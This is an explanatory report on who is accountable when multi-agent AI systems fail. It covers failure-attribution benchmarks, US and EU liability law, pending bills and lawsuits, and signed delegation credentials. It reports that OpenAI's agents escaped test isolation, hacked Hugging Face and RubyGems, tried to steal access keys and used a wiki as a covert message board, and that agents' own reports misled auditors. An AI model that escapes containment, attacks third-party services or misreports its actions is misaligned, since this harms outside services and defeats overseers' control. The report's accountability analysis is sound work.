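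The decisive step is the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. In one log, the agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent overlooked the film in tenth place, *Demon Slayer*. At step 19 the team gave the answer as five instead of six.

Zhang and colleagues compared three methods. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the entire log, then names the agent and the step. In the step-by-step method, it examines the steps in order until it finds the decisive error. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the process on that half. Binary search takes only about six decisions for a log of 52 steps, but one early mistake rules out the right answer.

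The best results were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step, as Du and Chen (2026), in *AUDITA*, recount.

### Progress by late 2026

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the strongest results on these logs. In its method, a model maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then flags steps that may have broken the task's requirements. The model traces where each suspected error came from and what it affected. Finally, it judges from the log, without rerunning the task, which step's correction would most plausibly have made the task succeed.

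*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, following recorded handoffs and details that recur in the log, such as numbers, so the model has less text to read. In the original order, these links could lead from Z's shipment back to the first message that mentioned 5,000, which was Y's. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 logs that average 156 steps.

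A much larger dataset, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failures, each produced by replaying a successful run up to a chosen point and then injecting an error. The exact point where each failure began is therefore known.

| Logs | Study | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
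| Who&When | Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, sample of 300 | Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA | Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Most of the progress in finding the right step seems to come from better methods. When Deng and colleagues simply gave GLM-5.2 the whole log, it named the right agent in 62.5% of cases but the right step in only 17.9%. It came within three steps of the right one in 68.5% of cases, but that is a lenient test because most of these logs are only about nine steps long.

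The scores on Who&When Pro need more caution, because injected errors may be easier to find than natural ones. On a different dataset, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that two trained classifiers were about 46 percentage points more accurate on injected failures than on natural ones. Single-agent logs may also be too easy. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left them out of its test on Who&When Pro because attribution on them was "nearly saturated".

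LongRCA is probably a better guide to a serious investigation, and even the best method tested on it missed the exact step in more than three-quarters of cases. Its logs are roughly 50,000 tokens each, whereas many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in ran to several million.

### When the fault lies in a handoff

In all these tests, the correct answer is one agent and one step. A classification of failures by Cemri and colleagues (2025) suggests why this can be misleading. They studied seven frameworks for running several agents together and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design or specification, misalignment between agents, and failure to verify the result. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these groups made up about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures, based on more than 200 logs. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes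 a collection of over 1,600 logs.

The second group includes withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. Suppose X's agent writes "500" and means single units, while Y's agent counts in boxes of ten and doesn't ask which was meant. Either agent could have prevented the mistake, X's by naming the unit or Y's by asking about it. An investigator who looked at only one of them would see a fairly ordinary message.

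In the breakdown that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports, misalignment between agents makes up 32.3% of failures. This category includes faulty handoffs, but also agents whose actions contradict their own reasoning, which is one agent's error. These contradictions account for 13.2 percentage points of the 32.3, and withheld information, ignored input and unasked questions together account for 9.5.

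When a handoff fails, which agent is blamed can depend on the rule used. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, X's agent would be at fault, because its omission came first. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the error and didn't. Under their rule, Y's agent would be at fault if it was supposed to confirm units.

Even people who apply the same rule sometimes disagree. Chen and colleagues had experts label 220 failures independently. The experts' agreement was 0.72 on the agent at fault and 0.64 on the faulty step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several plausible faulty steps for one failure instead of requiring a single choice, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows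 several causes.

Du and Chen also give each agent a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. If correcting either message about the 500 units would have prevented the bad order, X's and Y's agents each get a degree of 1. If two agents had each placed an order that was enough by itself to cause the harm, each would get a degree of 0.5. The degrees need not add up to 1, so this approach drops the theorem's Completeness condition.

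The approach was tested on teams of agents that solved school maths problems. In 138 of 145 failures, at least two agents were causes. But the experiment made this likely, because one agent had an explicit duty to combine the others' answers correctly, and it counted as a second cause whenever doing so would have prevented the failure. Companies that tell every agent to check its inputs will probably also find more failures with more than one cause.

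In Du and Chen's system, an agent is culpable only if it helped cause the harm and also broke a duty. When they changed the duties but not the events, 69.8% of the culpability verdicts changed. X, Y and Z would therefore need to agree in advance which agent must confirm the units.

A system that looks for one culprit may also find one where none exists. Du and Chen had Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, judge simulated accidents that were nobody's fault. It named someone every time, even though the instructions explicitly allowed it to answer "none".

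### What better records could fix

The unassigned responsibility in the theorem results from the rules for dividing responsibility, so it would remain even if everyone knew exactly what each agent had done. Better records and methods can, however, reduce failures to find the right step.

Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of Zhang and colleagues' cases, developers could not reliably identify the culprit from the logs, which contained what agents had written but left out much of what they had received. In their own dataset, they compared partial logs of this kind with full ones that included each agent's inputs and the system's set-up. Full logs raised models' accuracy in identifying the responsible agent from 54% to 66%, and in identifying the responsible step from 17% to 30%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step, to see whether a change would have prevented the failure,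 raised accuracy for the step to 33%. The models still got about two-thirds of the steps wrong, so missing records were only part of the difficulty.

Du and Chen prove that an auditor who sees only the record, even a perfect one, cannot both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every honest error that caused harm. Y's agent might follow all its rules for reading orders and still misunderstand "500". To discover this, the auditor would need to work out what X had wanted, which was the agent's own task. This limit is more useful in practice than the accountability horizon, because X could avoid it in this case by separately recording how many single units it needed.

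The agents' own explanations can also mislead an auditor. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) found that AI auditors tended to accept whatever origin the agents' reports gave for an error. Deleting the clause that named the origin improved the auditors' accuracy by 41.2 percentage points when the agents had been wrong, and reduced it by 14.7 points when they had been right. Both test environments were synthetic, but METR noticed a similar tendency in its own analysis agents. If Y's agent reported that X had asked for 5,000 units, an auditor would need X's original message to check that claim.

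## Liability law when agents from several companies cause harm

A court can hold a company liable once the claimant has proved certain facts about that company, and these facts differ between legal doctrines. They do not always include the one faulty step that led to the harm. A gap in the logs may therefore defeat one claim and hardly affect another.

The order for 5,000 components is mainly a contract dispute, which contract law handles fairly well. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, says the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets software make binding contracts even if nobody reviews them. Nearly every US state has adopted the Act. Y is likely to bear the loss whether its agent bought the components in Y's name or claimed to be buying for X. In the first case, Y probably owes Z for 5,000 units, while X owes Y for only 500. In the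 second, Z would have to show that X had authorised the purchase or had given Z reason to think so. This would probably fail because X never dealt with Z, but Z could then claim against Y for asserting an authority it did not have.

Liability is harder to assign when someone outside these contracts gets hurt. Suppose the extra units make the delivery ten times heavier, and the floor of X's loading bay collapses under it and injures a courier from another firm. The courier loses $60,000 in medical bills and wages, and a court values the pain at another $40,000. With no contract to rely on, the courier has to sue in tort, the law of wrongs that do not depend on an agreement.

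### Four ways for the courier to sue

An employer usually has to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer took every care. The claimant must prove that the person who caused the injury was an employee, committed a legal wrong, and was doing the job at the time. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense, so the courier may not be able to treat Y's agent as the careless employee.

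Dickinson Wright argues that classifying agents as tools works against companies, because a company cannot claim that its tool acted on its own. The classification also helps companies, because someone who uses a tool is normally liable only for their own carelessness, whereas an employer is also liable for an employee's.

Even if a court extended employers' liability to software, X would have a good defence to a claim about the other companies' agents. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that the doctrine needs a principal who authorised the agent's actions, and that this authorisation breaks down when agents choose each other across company boundaries. X authorised its agent to buy 500 units, but nobody at X chose Z's agent or knew that it would take part.

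Negligence is more promising. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was both the actual and the "proximate" cause of an injury that resulted in damages. Proximate cause excludes consequences too remote from the breach, and foreseeability is a large part of the test. The courier doesn't have to show that anyone chose the combination of agents. It may be enough to show that a careful company would have given Y's agent an order limit and that the limit would have blocked this order.

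The claim fails if all three companies were reasonably careful. Perhaps Y set a limit of 6,000 because it often buys in bulk, and X had no reason to tell its agent how much weight the floor could bear. The danger then came from the combination, which it was no one's job to check.

Companies may also dispute how much care anyone can expect of them. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, METR's Chris Painter warned that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Y could therefore argue that reasonable care does not include reading every message. The courier could reply that a company unable to supervise an agent should restrict what the agent can do. The courier has the better argument when an order limit would have cost Y almost nothing.

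A company that has only lost money has much less recourse under negligence law, because US courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. Z could not normally sue X, or the developer of Y's agent, for negligence over components that Z cannot sell.

The courier might instead blame a defective product. A court would first have to accept that an AI agent is a product. Dickinson Wright point to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead. The courier would then have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This could be a strong claim if Y's agent regularly confused boxes with single units.

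Liability law works badly if each agent was sound and only the combination was dangerous. The supplier of a sound component is generally not liable for the finished product unless it played a substantial part in the design. The assembler is liable for the whole. Srinivasan objects that this doctrine assumes fixed parts chosen in advance, whereas these agents chose each other in seconds. The developer of X's agent never specified Y's agent or Z's, and may never have heard of either. If a court decides that this developer was not the assembler, nobody can be sued as the maker of the "finished product".

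Finally, several companies can be jointly liable for one injury. The courier must prove that each was at fault and contributed to the harm. Srinivasan considers this nearly impossible without a record of what the agents passed on at each handoff, because nobody can tell which agent caused the harm and the court has no basis for dividing the fault.

Courts have dealt with missing evidence before. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. The Supreme Court of California made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. The courier could ask for the same treatment if X and Y had both been careless and the logs did not show whose agent changed the number. The rule would not help if X or Y had been careful, because both hunters in *Summers* were at fault.

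Joint liability also protects the courier if a defendant has no money. Suppose a California court finds Y 70% at fault and X 30%, and Y is bankrupt. California makes each of them liable for all of the courier's financial losses but only for its own share of the damages for pain. X would pay the full $60,000 for financial losses plus 30% of the $40,000 for pain, or $72,000 in total. The courier would not recover the other $28,000.

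### What AB 316 settles

Since January 2026, the Californian law AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* includes systems that vary in autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs, so it plainly covers AI agents.

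AB 316 does not create a new claim, so the courier would still have to prove a duty, a breach and the other elements of an existing one. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can also present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

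It may be hard to separate the barred defence from the permitted ones. Y cannot argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can argue that no careful company would have foreseen what the agent did. This argument sounds more persuasive the more autonomous the agent is, so Y could use it to revive the barred defence. A court could prevent this by asking, as Thompson would, whether Y should have expected oversized orders in general, rather than whether it could have predicted this particular one.

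Srinivasan complains that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. The wording suggests that each company loses it for its own agent. It is unclear whether Y may blame Z's agent, which Y neither developed nor modified, because Y could argue that sending an order to an agent is not the same as using it. In any case, AB 316 expressly lets Y argue that Z was at fault as a company. All three companies could therefore blame one another, and the court would again have to divide the fault using whatever logs it had.

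### European roles and products

The EU's AI Act divides most of its duties between providers, which put AI systems on the market after developing them or having them developed, and deployers, which use them. If Y bought its agent from a software company, that company is the provider and Y is the deployer. It is much less clear whether Y also becomes a deployer of Z's agent by sending it an order. Srinivasan points out that a deployer may not know which other agents took part, and that no company in the chain can see all of it.

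Clearer roles would do little for the courier, because the Act imposes safety duties and fines but does not itself give injured people a right to damages. Its strictest duties, including logging and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems such as those used in employment or critical infrastructure. Software that buys components for a factory is probably not high-risk. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone software and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

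The European Commission had planned to fill the gap with an AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties in the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back. Italy has its own decree, in force since 30 September, which lets people harmed by an AI system obtain evidence, benefit from a presumption of causation that the defendant may rebut, and claim directly from a liability insurer.

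The new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a claim throughout the EU. It treats software as a product, including AI and cloud services, and member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Lawyers' guides often still give the original wording, "after 9 December", which the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed. Products on the market before then stay under the 1985 directive, so the two sets of rules will overlap for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

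On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not yet published a draft law, although the government had indicated it would meet the deadline.

Under the Directive, the courier would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a court may consider a product's connections with other products and its ability to keep learning when judging whether it is defective. Once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). This helps the courier when Y has the logs and the courier does not, but disclosure does not help if nobody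 kept logs.

Liability law is still hard to apply to improvised combinations of agents. The definitions in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* allow claims against the makers of components as well as whole products. But the Directive attributes a connected component to a product only if the product's manufacturer controlled the connection or consented to it, and under the preamble, merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. A provider that lets its agent contact any other agent may therefore not have consented to the connection with Z's agent. The courier might then have to show that one of the agents was defective by itself.

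X, Y and Z could not use the Directive, because only natural persons can claim. Even a private buyer could not recover money that a shopping agent had wasted. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has proposed that the UK also extend strict product liability to software and AI. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

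### How contracts move the loss

However the law assigns liability, the companies can shift the loss among themselves by contract. Dickinson Wright report that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan similarly makes its clients bear losses caused by its AI agent. If Y rented its agent on such terms, it would probably bear the cost of the surplus components even if a fault in the agent had caused the order.

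A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and the courier did not agree to the provider's terms with Y. If the courier proves that the provider designed the agent negligently, the provider cannot use those terms as a defence. The Product Liability Directive also prevents companies from excluding their liability to an injured person by contract.

Suppose the court orders the provider to pay the courier the full $100,000. If the terms also include an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse, the provider can try to recover the money from Y. If Y is bankrupt, the provider bears the loss. The courier still keeps the payment, because the terms affect only which company bears the loss.

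That still matters for safety because a provider that can pass its losses on has less reason to prevent them, while Y can limit what its agent buys but cannot retrain the model. Some American proposals would restrict contract terms that shift losses in this way. A draft bill by Senator Mark Warner would give the providers of certain agents duties to users that no contract could waive, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", according to the table of contents on Congress.wiki.

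Warner's draft would also forbid these providers from handing authority to other agents without the user's specific consent. A person would then have approved the next agent in the chain, which would remove one of the difficulties in tort law. But at 10,000 orders a day, users might soon give that approval without thinking.

### The Senate bill and California's suit

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to computers without authorisation and lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. When agents break into computers, the difficulty is usually proving intent, because this is hard to do against a company that did not know what its agents were doing. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under a similar California law and may face the same problem.

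On 1 October 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. It would make operators liable under the existing Act if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused damage or loss by hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask courts to block offenders.

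The theory of fault for developers is close to negligence. Applied to facts like those of the Hugging Face break-in, it would make knowledge easy to prove, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The argument would be about whether its attempts to isolate them were reasonable safeguards. (The bill could not create criminal liability for the break-in itself, since the US Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws.)

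The rule for operators is harder to interpret. Recklessness normally means that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it, and a court would struggle to decide what an AI agent "knew". MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an op-ed in which Hawley instead wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". That version would be easier to apply because it concerns a person's decision.

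Neither version would help with the order for 5,000 components, because nobody hacked anything. The bill's prospects are also doubtful, because President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

On 16 November, California used existing law to sue OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants it has not yet named. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

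Under this theory the agents' motives hardly matter, and the state doesn't need to prove which of about 700 agents did what. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames OpenAI's decisions before and during the tests. The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May, June and early July are good evidence for this.

The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. In one alleged incident on 20 September, an agent escaped during a training run, and OpenAI detected it within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. If that is right, the faster responses OpenAI promised in August were either not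 yet in place or did not work.

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with such behaviour, and that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Thompson would reject the second point as an excuse, but it may have some legal relevance, because a court can consider what other careful companies do when deciding what was reasonable. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

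California wants an injunction, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is very little for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading statement. The state is not seeking damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim for its losses.

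### Whether the law needs new rules

Lawyers at Dickinson Wright think that much existing law applies to AI agents. They cite the rules on tools and contracts, as well as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own answers.

But that case involved one company and one chatbot. The principle that a company is responsible for its own tools applies to three companies in the courier's case, but it does not settle how much each should pay or what happens if all three were careful. Existing law therefore works best when a contract covers the loss or someone left out an obvious safeguard. Those may well be most cases for now, since few businesses yet connect agents deliberately.

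Software is not a legal agent, but the legal scholar Noam Kolt would still build on agency law. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares AI agents with human agents, who may know more than their principals, use their discretion badly or be disloyal. Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on software that is fast and hard to interpret. He therefore proposes three principles for new legal and technical arrangements: inclusivity, which means designing agents to consider interests beyond the user's; visibility into what agents do; and liability for the harm they cause.

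Inclusivity is hard to reconcile with agency law, which is based on loyalty to the principal. X wants its agent to get the lowest price, even if Z would be better off with a higher one. If the agent also has to weigh Z's interests, X cannot be sure whom the agent is working for, and a court would have to decide how much weight was enough. A narrower duty not to harm outsiders would avoid this problem, but negligence law already imposes a similar duty on X.

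Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, all at Harvard, take their model from medieval English law on animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether an accountable person or organisation stands behind them, as Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes:

| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims | Fox: society mostly tolerates it |
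| Higher risk | Pit bull: closer regulation, and the owner is liable | Wolf: regulators keep it away from anything dangerous |

Weinstock suggests that the most dangerous ownerless systems should carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owner and permissions. If nobody can trace an agent to a person, he would make the agent itself liable, as a corporation is, and insurance pools or public funds might pay.

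The animal comparison shows why ownership matters, but it classifies one animal at a time. X, Y and Z each own a fairly harmless purchasing or sales agent, so each agent would count as a Pomeranian, even though together they injured the courier. Treating an agent as a corporation has a more serious drawback, because an untraceable agent, unlike a corporation, may have no assets to pay with, and a company could escape liability by making its agents harder to trace. *Harvard Magazine* presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, but investigators could identify the owner of those agents.

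Srinivasan, who deals most directly with chains like this one, proposes that regulators require a log at every handoff showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Legislators would also decide in advance how to divide liability among developers whose agents combined without a person's direct authorisation. They could choose joint liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

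A default payer would let the courier receive compensation without first working out which company was responsible. But the presumption could easily fall on the wrong company. The developer of X's agent might have to pay because that agent started the chain, even though Y's agent multiplied the order, and the evidence that could clear the developer would be in Y's logs. If Y's agent counts as the orchestrator because it chose Z's, the presumption would still fall on the developer of Y's agent and not on Y, which could have set the order limit. A presumption against any company that failed to keep its logs would be fairer and would give each company a reason to keep them.

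Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that full logs would not end every dispute either. Srinivasan also wants each agent to have a verifiable identity that links it to its developer.

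## Agent identity and signed records of authority

In May 2026, unknown users flooded RubyGems, a public registry for sharing software written in Ruby. RubyGems stopped new registrations for four days. Another four months later, outside researchers published evidence that the users were OpenAI's agents, which they had to infer largely from patterns in the agents' behavior. Srinivasan's proposal to give each agent a verifiable identity is meant to make such inference unnecessary.

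### The RubyGems episode

Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) report in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that agents submitted over 2,000 packages to RubyGems on 11 and 12 May. Packages normally contain code for other programmers to use, but many of these fetched public web pages, including pages from British local councils. The agents exploited RubyDoc.info, a separate site that automatically builds documentation for new packages, by writing packages whose code ran on its servers. They also tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a previously unknown flaw, but the researchers don't know whether this worked.

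At the time, The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody knew who was behind the attack. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed it as the author. This is weak evidence of a link to OpenAI by itself, because anyone can type those letters, including someone who wants to embarrass the company.

The resemblance to another incident is better evidence that the RubyGems agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents used a German wiki as a message board in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the RubyGems agents accessed 49 of the same files and used the same retrieval methods. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the findings, also found this similarity the most convincing point.

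After the report appeared in September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, for what it called "benign tasks". According to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI had asked them to fill in spreadsheets and write reports. Those tasks don't explain the attempt to steal access keys, even if OpenAI described them accurately.

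The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison pointed out that, if so, OpenAI had either missed the attack in its own logs or found it and kept quiet, and that both would be bad. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. RubyGems still could not confirm that automated agents were responsible, Infobae's *La IA vuelve a atacar* (2026) reported.

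### Signatures and the people behind them

A digital signature relies on a pair of linked numbers called keys. An agent uses its private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. If X's agent signed a request for 500 units and someone altered the number to 5,000, the check would fail.

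Checking a signature shows which key signed a message, but not who controls that key. The agents that attacked Hugging Face signed some of their messages with keys they had made themselves, so a reader could tell that two messages came from the same key but could not tell which company was responsible for it. The reader can learn that only if someone they already trust vouches for the key. That person or organization can do so with a credential, which is a signed statement about the key and its holder.

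*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the link between an agent and a person or company "identity binding". Someone first authenticates the legal identity, then links it to the agent or to the agent's actions. The paper compares this to car number plates, which let the authorities find a driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road. An agent's credential could work the same way.

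Another proposal is to give each instance of an agent its own ID. The ID would also hold information such as certificates showing which tools the instance can use or how much autonomy it has. A careful supplier could refuse to deal with an instance that lacked a certificate, much as web browsers warn people about insecure sites.

If RubyGems had required such an ID in May, it would have helped mainly by letting RubyGems refuse uploads without one. An ID linked to OpenAI would also have let RubyGems contact the company on the first day or suspend every account linked to it, but OpenAI would presumably not have given these agents IDs for RubyGems, because they were not supposed to have full internet access. The requirement would also have shut out volunteers who publish code under a pseudonym, unless RubyGems had some other way to admit them.

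IDs are also of little use until many services recognise them. Chan and colleagues contrast IDs with tools for supervising an agent or undoing its actions, which can help a company even if nobody else adopts them.

### The order as a chain of credentials

Websites already use a standard called OAuth 2.0 to grant apps limited access. When someone lets an app read their online calendar, for example, the app receives a token that it presents with each request. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that one app connects directly to one service. Neither assumption holds when an order passes from X to Y to Z within seconds.

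Companies that use OAuth unchanged may let an agent reuse a person's token, so the records show the person and not the agent, or they may give the agent a permanent key with far more power than it needs. *AI Identity* describes an alternative called token exchange. The agent presents its own credential with the user's token and receives a new token that names the user and the agent in separate fields.

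*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) builds on the same standards. It proposes a way for a third party to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has delegated to it.

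Applied to the 500 components, with Y's agent buying on X's behalf, the chain might look like this:

| Document | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First credential | X | X's agent may buy up to 500 single units, at no more than $12 each, before 5 pm. It may delegate once. |
| Second credential | X's agent | Y's agent may buy up to 500 single units for X, at no more than $11 each, before 4 pm. It may not delegate. |
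| Order | Y's agent | A request to Z for a number of units, with both credentials attached. |

Z's software starts with X's public key, which it must have obtained from a source it trusts. It uses that key to check the first credential, which contains the public key of X's agent. It uses this second key to check the second credential, which contains the public key of Y's agent, and uses that third key to check the order. Then it compares the order with the limits in the chain. If the order is for 5,000 units and the chain allows only 500, Z's software can reject it. Nobody has to read a message, so the check works at machine speed.

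Z can also use the chain to tell some innocent explanations from mistakes. If Y's agent had pooled ten customers' requests, it could attach ten chains for 500 units each, and Z could see that they added up to 5,000.

However, none of this constrains Y if Y buys in its own name. Y's agent would then present a credential from Y, and if Y had set a limit of 6,000 units, an order for 5,000 would be valid. Z might never see X's request. The signed record would not stop the order, but X could use it afterwards to prove that it had asked Y for only 500.

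*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, would forbid agents from passing on more permission than they hold. Anyone checking a chain of delegation would have to check all of it. The proposal also recommends time limits and would let companies cap the length of a chain.

Narrowing the authority passed on at each step does not necessarily limit the total that agents can buy. X's agent could authorise two brokers to buy 500 units each. Neither would have more authority than X's agent, but together they could buy 1,000. Y's agent could also show the same credentials to ten suppliers, each of which would see a valid order for 500. To prevent this, the suppliers would need a shared record of how much of X's permission had already been used, or X would have to approve each purchase centrally.

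A credential can describe an agent's abilities as well as its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to use everything in a patient's file, but the agent cannot process a specialist's video. It makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a routine caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the credential had stated that the agent could read only text, the portal could have requested a human review.

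They also propose software that translates permissions written in ordinary language into precise rules. X's manager could write "buy what we need for October", and the software would turn it into 500 units. But if the translation were wrong, Z would see a valid credential for the wrong number, so the manager would need to approve the precise rule and not just the sentence.

### Withdrawing authority

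X can withdraw its permission in two main ways. It can issue credentials that expire after a few minutes and stop renewing them, or it can publish a list of cancelled credentials for Z to check. If X cancels the first credential in the chain, every credential that depends on it also becomes invalid, provided Z checks the whole chain.

Both methods leave a period when a stolen key may still work. If Z downloads the list once an hour, a thief may be able to use the key of X's agent for up to an hour after X cancels it. At X's rate of 10,000 orders a day, that is enough time for about 400 orders. Z could ask X about every order instead, but trade would then stop whenever X's server failed.

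Withdrawal also doesn't affect orders that Z has already accepted. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", which would void or undo an agent's actions, as the exchanges cancelled trades after the Flash Crash. Z could agree to wait ten minutes before shipping each order so that X could cancel it. The companies would have to agree beforehand on when X may cancel, since Z may have turned away other customers in the meantime.

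### China's identity layer

If an agent's credential names its owner, every shop and platform the agent visits can collect that name. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese national system intended to make owners traceable without revealing their identities to businesses. The researchers wrote before the system's public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so they explain the design but have no figures on how it performs in practice.

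A person first goes through a Ministry of Public Security identity check that includes a face scan. The ministry then sends only a confirmation and a reference number, without the person's name, to the State Information Center, the public institution that runs the agent system. The number is specific to that person and institution, so another organisation would receive a different number for the same person. The center then issues the person a digital identifier.

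To link an agent, the person installs connecting software and registers the agent's public key with the center. The center issues a credential that ties the key to the person's digital identifier. The private key stays with the agent. To link another agent, the person registers its public key but doesn't repeat the face scan.

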